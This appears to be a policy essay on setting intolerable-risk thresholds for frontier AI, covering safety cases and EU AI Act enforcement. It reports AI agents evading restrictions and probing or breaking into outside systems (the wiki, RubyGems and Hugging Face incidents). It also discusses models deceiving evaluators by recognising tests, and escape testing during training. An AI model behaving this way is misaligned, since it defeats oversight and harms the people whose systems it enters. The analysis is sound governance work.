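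The paper concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. Crossing a threshold might lead to more testing, or to notifying a regulator who could veto the release. This was reasonable advice to companies in 2024, but a law against intolerable risk needs binding rules. It could use the uncertain risk estimates to set compulsory capability thresholds.

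### Berkeley's list

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley went straight to the abilities. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover eight categories of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
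- deception
- toxic content, including child abuse imagery
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption.

Their principles mostly reflect caution about what tests can show. Thresholds should leave a margin of safety, and some should disregard safeguards, because users can often get round them. Evaluators should test models in combination with other models and tools, and compare the results with a suitable baseline. They should estimate the likelihood of each bad outcome alongside its severity, and use qualitative assessments where they can't quantify the risk. People beyond the AI industry should help to set the thresholds, and developers should have to show that they are within them.

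Raman and colleagues treat intolerable risks as absolute. That is the right meaning of the word, but it is hard to apply to a list as long as theirs. One threshold covers systems that can displace a substantial number of jobs when there are no measures such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live. A government should want to prevent that, but a safety regulator would have to judge the country's welfare policy before it could say whether a developer had broken the law.

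The weapons threshold is much more precise. A model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any one of the following:

- raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100
- takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

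Suppose amateurs score 20 on a test of planning, experts score 60, and amateurs with the model score 40. The 20-point gain closes half the gap between amateurs and experts, so the model crosses the threshold. Researchers can measure this gain in an uplift study, in which one group uses the model and the internet, another uses only the internet, and experts grade both groups' work.

The 25-point figure is a judgement. Raman and colleagues chose it to leave room below the point at which a beginner performs like an expert, and they compare it to an early-warning level that Anthropic had used. The first test can miss large relative increases when an attack is unlikely to succeed. A model that raised the chance of success from 1% to 25% would make success 25 times as likely but fall one point short, although one of the other tests might catch it.

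Under the second threshold, a model is intolerable if it is capable of "substantially and persistently deceiving its evaluators about its capabilities or safety properties". Such a model could hide its other dangerous abilities, so the other thresholds depend on this one. Raman and colleagues are highly confident in this threshold but admit that it needs a measurable form. They suggest one, with much less confidence, in which the risk is intolerable if the model can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that the model's aims match its developer's.

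Guessing would score 50%, and setting the threshold ten points higher is again a judgement. On a test of 100 questions, guessing would reach 60 about 3% of the time, so a regulator would need a much longer test. A model with no tendency to deceive might also pass 60% because the tests look artificial. It would be worse to miss a model that already recognised tests, which, as Raman and colleagues point out, could answer at random and score 50% indefinitely.

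Most of the other thresholds depend on words such as "substantial" and "sufficient". Raman and colleagues expect others to add probabilities and tolerances, and say they are not drawing definitive red lines. Their two detailed thresholds would give a regulator something to test, but the regulator would still have to make most of the hard decisions itself.

### Risks that do not add up

In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues examined how developers decide whether a risk is acceptable and found several unsolved problems. The most basic is how to connect the criteria to actual harm. Capability thresholds usually don't account for outside conditions, such as the number of attackers, so it is hard to say how strong the matching safeguard should be. Capability tests are even less suitable for harms to fundamental rights, because test performance may not reveal them.

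Companies' frameworks also prescribe different responses to a crossed threshold, and many leave no safety margin for weak tests or for improvements to the model after release. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company.

It is also unclear how to judge a model as a whole. A model may slightly increase the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons but greatly increase the spread of false information. Risk managers in other industries sometimes add up weighted risk scores, or accept a new risk if the company has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer easily to AI, where the harms vary so much, and leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

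One intolerable risk should be enough to breach the duty. If a developer could offset a dangerous biological ability with better cyber defences, the duty would become another cost-benefit test. Risks that are tolerable individually can also add up to an intolerable total, both within one model and across developers. Where several risks could cause the same harm, such as mass deaths, a regulator could cap their combined probability. Deaths and discrimination cannot be added in this way, and it would be better to regulate them separately than to invent an exchange rate between them.

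### From 50 deaths to a million

A starting point for a numerical threshold is HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The simplest way to extend it to other death tolls is to hold frequency times deaths constant.

1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

For an event that kills a million people, the limit is therefore 0.01 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 100 million a year.

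| Deaths | Highest frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The extended limit would forbid the imaginary chemical plant that passed a literal reading of HSE's criterion. The plant's 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing ten million people is 100,000 times the new limit.

Other regulators' limits only loosely support these numbers. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British standard for transporting dangerous substances, which treats a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and a Swiss standard for tunnels and fixed installations, which sets the limit at 1 in a billion. The extended figure of 1 in 100,000 lies between the two, but the Swiss limit is 10,000 times stricter than that figure.

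Holding the product constant also assumes that a million deaths at once are exactly 20,000 times as bad as 50. Someone who thinks large disasters are worse than that might hold frequency times the square of deaths constant. The limit for a million deaths would then be 1 in 2 trillion a year.

#### What the limit would mean for one model

Suppose the concern is a biological attack. A developer can't test for "a million deaths a year", so the limit has to be restated in terms of how much the model helps an attacker. The following assumptions are illustrative, and the two numerical inputs are invented.

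- The limit of 1 in 100 million a year applies to one model and to this kind of attack alone.
- Deaths anywhere in the world count.
- Only attacks that would have failed without the model count, and the comparison is with a world without AI models.
- Somewhere in the world, a group capable of using the model's help makes a serious attempt once every ten years on average. The model does not lead more groups to try.
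- One in 100 successful attacks kills a million people or more.

The chance that the model causes such a disaster in a given year is then:

attempts a year × added chance of success per attempt × share of successes that kill a million

Dividing the limit by the last term gives 1 in a million, the highest allowed annual chance that the model enables a successful attack of any size. Dividing that by 0.1 attempts a year gives 1 in 100,000, the most the model can add to a single attempt's chance of success under the limit.

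| Changed assumption | Most the model may add to one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attempts happen every year | 1 in 1 million |
| Attempts happen once a century | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 successes kills a million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 successes kills a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ten models share the limit | 1 in 1 million |

A tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold. The answer is 1 in 10 million if attempts and lethality are both ten times higher, and 1 in 1,000 if both are ten times lower. Nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of ten, so a regulator could not honestly write any of the answers into law as the correct one.

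The calculation is still useful, because all the answers are tiny. To show with 95% confidence that a model adds less than 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 realistic attempts with no successes. Even the highest answer, 1 in 1,000, would require about 3,000 attempts, and uplift studies have far fewer participants than that. If such a study finds that a model clearly improves people's ability to carry out a mass-casualty attack, the model without safeguards is almost certainly over the limit, whichever inputs the regulator uses.

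Berkeley's weapons threshold looks lenient by comparison. A model that added just under 25 percentage points to the success of a whole attack would exceed the starting limit about 25,000 times over, so to bring it back within the limit, its safeguards could fail against no more than about 1 in 25,000 serious groups. The comparison is a little unfair, because Berkeley measures each stage of an attack separately and a large gain at one stage may add little to the whole. Raman and colleagues also have a good reason not to forbid every detectable gain, because developers would then prefer insensitive tests. A regulator could meet both concerns by writing the tests itself and requiring evidence about safeguards whenever a test shows a clear gain. It would impose a ban only if the developer failed to produce that evidence.

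### How wide the estimates are

Several groups have tried to replace invented inputs with estimated ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method, published by Murray and co-authors in 2025, that divides a typical attack into steps and estimates how each would go without AI. It then uses test scores and other indicators to estimate how much a model changes each step, and combines the results statistically. Barrett and co-authors applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In a simple version, a gang uses AI to find email addresses at small businesses, write malicious software and compose convincing messages. The model saves time and skill at each step, so the gang attacks more often and succeeds more often. A group led by Wisakanto adapted techniques from aerospace and nuclear safety to work forwards from a model's abilities and backwards from the harm.

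Dividing an attack into steps makes the assumptions visible, but errors can multiply. Suppose a model has five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all five are too low by that much, the total is too low by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, the typical error is closer to a factor of 12. Experts who share the same training and read the same reports probably make related mistakes, so the actual error may be closer to 243 than the assumption of independence suggests.

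Estimates of how often laboratory research could cause a pandemic are very wide, even with decades of experience to draw on. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, which estimated that accidental releases could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. Other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind that range. There is no comparable record for loss of control over an AI system.

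If such a pandemic killed at least a million people, even Gryphon's optimistic estimate of once in 13,000 years would be about 7,700 times the extended limit of 1 in 100 million a year. If 100 laboratories shared the risk equally, each would still be at 77 times the limit. Either society already tolerates laboratory research that it should not, or a criterion designed for chemical sites becomes unrealistically strict when extended this far. An AI developer would certainly argue the second. That is a fair objection to the number, but it doesn't justify using the risk from laboratories as a benchmark for accepting a further risk from AI.

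### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A safety case lets a developer argue that its system is safe without a reliable estimate of every risk. The developer has to explain why its evidence is enough, and the reviewer assumes at the start that the system is unsafe. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when regulators in industries such as energy and transport began to doubt that following detailed design rules made a plant safe. Some high-hazard industries in Britain already have to submit them, but the debate about using them for frontier AI is still at an early stage, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

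*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a safety case might contain. Its example is an imaginary model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that anyone with a free account can use.

| Part | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|
| Scope | How it built the model, who can use it, which safeguards are in place and how long the argument remains valid |
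| Objective | An annual probability below 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, because it stays below a set of capability limits |
| Evidence | A study of possible risks, expert advice on the limits, test results, outside attempts to misuse the model, and a forecast of improvements after release |

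The scope includes an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of improvements in prompts and tools and for extra training equal to 10% of the original computation, and must write a new case if the model exceeds either allowance. The objective is illustrative and is 100 times stricter than the extended British figure for 1,000 deaths.

A developer could use the same structure to show that it meets a duty not to impose intolerable risks. The case would have to show that the developer followed its own safety framework and explain why following it keeps the risk tolerable. Once models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument has to change to show that the developer's safeguards work, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

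#### How a reviewer would attack it

A good reviewer would first look for what is missing from the case. If the study of possible risks considered only well-known pathogens, the case would not cover new ones, even if every later test were perfect. The reviewer would then ask why the capability limits were set where they were. Suppose the experts chose a limit because beginners below it rarely produce a workable plan. That falls far short of showing a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the developer would need further evidence, such as how few groups try and how many fail at later stages.

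The reviewer next examines the tests. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its users will. Small changes in the wording of a question can also alter the results. The reviewer could repeat the tests with better tools and further training of the model, and look for signs that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The reviewer should also compare the scope of the case with the company's plans. A case that relies on staff investigating suspicious accounts no longer holds for a version that customers can download and run themselves.

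These proposals all require a reviewer who doesn't depend on the developer. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external assessments, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, defines the scope and may be able to block publication. Possible remedies include public funding, a list of assessors that the regulator rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

Safety cases have critics even in older industries. There is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective, and a long document can give false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues question whether a method for mature technology suits one whose dangers are numerous and poorly understood, since a safety case can't rule out a risk that nobody has imagined. Fixed rules would also miss such a risk, but a safety case at least makes the developer set out its assumptions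 where someone can challenge them.

### Before the model exists

Most of this work concerns the decision to release a model, while the proposed duty also covers development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models grow.

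Showing that a model is safe to train takes different evidence from showing that it is safe to release. A model in training has no customers yet, so the main questions are whether it could escape its test environment, be stolen, or misbehave without staff noticing. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release.

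Failed escape attempts are good evidence that the methods those models tried don't work, but weaker evidence about the next model, which may be better at escaping. A case for training would therefore need to limit how far the run may go before the developer repeats the tests, much like the expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that OpenAI's approach would be enough but thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it is now. That seems about right. The weakness for legal purposes is that OpenAI writes the case and its own committees judge it. A law could keep the documents but have someone outside OpenAI judge the case.

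### Asking the public

A safety case needs an objective, which tests and arguments cannot supply. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators elsewhere have set theirs by copying other industries, while others have looked at the risks people already accept or weighed costs against benefits.

The risks people already accept are a poor guide to how much risk of an AI catastrophe is tolerable. Drivers accept the danger of the road because they want to get somewhere, and they can choose to drive less, but someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used a chatbot. Copying another industry's limit is also difficult, because the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ so much between industries. Maritime regulators have weighed benefits against deaths using a ratio they took from aviation, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Applied to AI, this measure would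 miss much of the value of scientific discoveries. It would also allow a developer to impose more risk as its sales grew, which an intolerable-risk duty is meant to prevent.

Asking people directly would be better, but the answers would depend heavily on the wording. The poll Ritchie cited on an independent regulator does not show what level of risk that regulator should enforce. A useful question would state the harm, its probability, the period and what people would get in return. Raman and colleagues suggest that people might tolerate quite different amounts of risk depending on whether they are asked about lives lost or quality of life. Few people have firm views on the difference between a 1 in 100 million risk and a 1 in 10 million risk, so a panel with time to hear evidence would probably give more stable answers than a quick poll.

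Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and co-authors in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set intolerable-risk thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to trigger an immediate halt when a model breached one. This supports taking the decision away from companies, but AI experts are not a representative sample of the people who would bear the risk.

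### Who should set the level?

Experts are needed to estimate how likely a disaster is and whether a safeguard would prevent it, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Companies have the most information, but they profit from a lenient limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Raman and colleagues would have governments decide how severe a harm society can accept, and developers prove that their models stay within that level.

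OpenAI partly agrees. In September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules in the United States, with requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The company has also said that decisions about AI that improves itself without human involvement must rest on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It later proposed shared limits that would start with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

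Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The body could do valuable work on test methods, because the companies know most about them and a common approach would let a regulator compare their results. It should not decide how much risk is tolerable, because its founders would then be setting the limit on their own products.

In Britain, Parliament and a regulator could each set part of the standard, so the choice between them matters less than it may seem. Parliament could state the harm it wants to prevent and approve a range for the probability, such as 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 billion a year for a million deaths. The regulator would turn that range into capability thresholds, revise them as the evidence changed, and publish its reasons. A range would be more honest than a single figure and would still rule out a lot. MPs may well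 dislike voting for any number of deaths, but ministers made a similar judgement about Canvey Island.

Parliament's authority has a limit that did not arise at Canvey Island. Most of the million people in the example would probably live abroad and have no vote in Britain. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one. A British limit that counted only British deaths would be about a hundred times too lenient for a pandemic that killed people evenly around the world, since Britain has less than 1% of the world's population.

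## The EU AI Act, where companies set criteria and the AI Office supervises

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It sets no limit on how much risk may remain, which leaves most of that decision to the developers. The Act's requirement seems to be the only general duty in force anywhere for frontier developers to reduce the risks of their models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

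### Which models are covered

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". This definition covers the catastrophes the British proposal seems aimed at, along with many other risks.

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the fixed threshold that Ritchie and colleagues suggested for Britain. The Commission can change the Act's threshold without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

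A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must support that claim, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 places four duties on the provider of such a model:

1. evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including structured attempts to make it misbehave
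2. assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU that may come from its development, sale or use
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
4. keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

The second is the general safety duty, which is weak if read literally, because a developer that cuts a severe risk by a tenth has mitigated it. Article 55 has no equivalent of the British test of gross disproportion.

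The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

### The code's acceptance procedure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail missing from the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

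The code is voluntary. A developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, or show the Commission that another method is adequate. Signing the code gives less protection than following an Ofcom code, because the Act gives a legal presumption of compliance only to developers that follow formal European standards.

Each signatory writes a safety framework for the AI Office and a report on each model. The signatory must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable.

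1. For each risk, the developer defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. (For risks outside the four, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit.)
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justifies why this keeps them acceptable.
3. It assesses the model and applies the tiers with a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements after testing, for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, and for safeguards that fail.
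4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. It proceeds only if they are. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going on, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

In a hypothetical example, two companies have identical models that score 44 out of 100 on a test of how much help they give with a known pathogen. The first company starts its next tier at 50 and adds a margin of 8 to the model's score, because its earlier models gained about that much after release. The total is 52, so it treats the model as having reached the tier and strengthens its safeguards. The second company starts the tier at 60 and adds a margin of 5. Its total is 49, so it releases the model with its existing safeguards.

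Both companies have measurable tiers, a margin and a written justification, so the second is not obviously in breach. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that the second company's tier or margin was not "appropriate", and the code contains no number to compare them with. The code also requires a judgement about overall risk but does not resolve how to combine very different risks, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues raise.

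### Which words bind a developer to a result

| Wording | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| "Assess and mitigate" systemic risks (Article 55) | Reduce them, to no stated level |
| Ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity (Article 55) | Achieve a result, which the Commission can judge |
| Define "appropriate" tiers (code) | Write criteria of reasonable quality |
| "Justify" how the tiers keep risk acceptable (code) | Give reasons, which the AI Office can challenge |
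| Proceed only if risks "are determined to be acceptable" (code) | Act consistently with its own decision |
| Take measures to "ensure" that risks "are and will remain acceptable" (code) | Achieve a result, by its own criteria |

The code allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are "determined to be" acceptable, so a developer that follows the procedure honestly but reaches the wrong answer seems to have kept its promise. It would have broken the promise if the code required the risks to be acceptable in fact. The stricter promise to "ensure" acceptable risk applies once the developer has found a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will.

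The code normally requires independent evaluators to test the model too, but they can't stop a release. A developer is exempt from this requirement if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

Article 55 still applies to a developer that has followed the code. The Commission could therefore argue that a company had honestly accepted a risk it should have reduced, and a court would have to decide how far a company must reduce a risk to "mitigate" it.

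### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the code's signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon and IBM also signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and complained that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, did not include DeepSeek or the other leading Chinese developers.

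Meta refused to sign the code, though it had accepted the Seoul commitments a year earlier. The code's wording is less dramatic than that of the commitments, but signatories must show a body that can fine them how they comply. Meta must still comply with Article 55. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and model access, since it would know less about how they complied.

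### The powers since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers about the new duties, in "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission still calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice", but since 2 August 2026 it can do the following when a dialogue isn't enough:

- Under Article 91, it can request documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if the information is insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access, including to source code.
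- Under Article 93, it can require safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, given misleading information, refused access or ignored a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

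For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest possible fine would be €1.5 billion. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop could hurt the company more. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

Article 93 concerns a model's availability in the EU and contains no express power to halt training. A developer ordered to withdraw a model from the EU could comply fully while continuing to improve it in California.

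The AI Office also has an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and a complaints procedure for businesses that build on someone else's model. The public has a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover breaches of Article 55.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported two days later, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

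That figure is a poor measure of safety enforcement. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. One concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, this second set went to the "more than 30" companies, which had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues.

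The Commission has not named the recipients of its security requests. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it did not send them to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A leading developer may therefore have received no formal request.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Article 101, however, allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model.

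On 7 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission was examining an incident report from OpenAI. By 11 October officials were reviewing the replies to the August requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December there was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine.

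Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Ofcom took seven months to get from its first safety duties to its first fine. But the legal right to test a model doesn't guarantee quick access to it. The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following American export control orders, and that an EU official told the news agency AFP this could happen again.

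### Models used only inside a company

Part of the Act applies before release. A developer must notify the Commission while it is still building a model with systemic risk, and Article 55 mentions risks that come from development. But Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The most natural reading that reconciles these provisions is that a developer must have dealt with the risks by the time it launches the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reads the Act roughly this way.

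The Act can also cover a model that a company doesn't sell. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, exempts purely internal use that meets neither condition. An unreleased model that checks customers' messages would therefore be covered. One that only runs experiments and helps to train its successor would probably be exempt, however capable it was. A regulator could argue that a model that writes most of a product's code is essential to that product, but nobody seems to have tested this.

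Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. They think the Commission made the problem worse by withdrawing a proposed directive that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) records renewed calls for such liability rules.

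Regnier rejects the criticism. He says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against any provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the EU's internal market.

Regnier's reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). The article does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, but the Act defines that as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental escape. He has a better argument under Recital 97, since an agent that breaks into a European company's computers may well affect people's rights. Even then, the Commission would gain authority only after something had gone wrong. The British proposal would avoid the dispute by covering development outright.

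The code may cover more than the Act does. In April, when Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in the EU, Regnier said that signatories had to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be" offered there, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Signatories also promise to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable. It is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise about work that the Act excludes.

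### When is an incident serious?

As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The European duty depends on the definition of a "serious incident", which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. A malfunction qualifies if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these:

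- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list covers only harms that have already happened. The code adds deadlines for signatories, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention.

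Events in 2026 tested this definition. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to get round their restrictions and exploit flaws in the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied.

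The Next Web and ABC Color both link the report that Regnier confirmed on 7 September to the wiki incident. Eleven days later, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was late.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw there. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. If the researchers are right and the agents failed, the attempt may have harmed nobody, and OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. But such an attempt would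 still be a clear warning that the company had lost control of its agents.

OpenAI had notified the Commission of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Euractiv infers from the pattern that OpenAI interprets "serious" narrowly. That interpretation may be legally correct, which is a good reason to change the definition of "serious".

Lawyers disagree about whether even the Hugging Face incident had to be reported. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that it probably did not, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If Küsters is right, the Commission learned of the year's best-known AI security incident through voluntary disclosure.

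GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the centre behind the 2025 British proposal, recommends that companies report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the worst ones, which the EU does not require. Developers would object that agents make small mistakes constantly and that the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. A narrower rule could avoid this by requiring reports only when an agent gains, or tries to gain, access to an outside system without its developer's permission.

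Even with a better definition, a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and it was outside researchers who found the agents on the wiki. A wider duty to report could discourage companies from looking for incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI would go further and test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

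### Is this self-regulation?

Critics have good reason to call the system self-regulation. The developer chooses the tiers, the margin and many of the tests, and then decides whether it has passed. It also has some choice about which risks to examine. European lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected to this in March 2025, while experts were still drafting the code. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that the Act had already settled which risks providers must assess, and that those to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were at its core. The final code makes only four risks compulsory for everyone, so a company has more freedom to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to democracy than to ignore biological weapons.

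The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has about 125 staff, of whom 36 were in the unit that evaluates models when enforcement began. That is three people per developer if they are split among a dozen developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would not remove the political obstacle. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology.

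The usual reply is that only the developers know enough to set the criteria, which is a stronger version of Schuett and colleagues' argument for broad principles. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led standards in September, on the grounds that safety practices are changing quickly. The companies accepted a role for government oversight and said that common standards could prevent a "race to the bottom".

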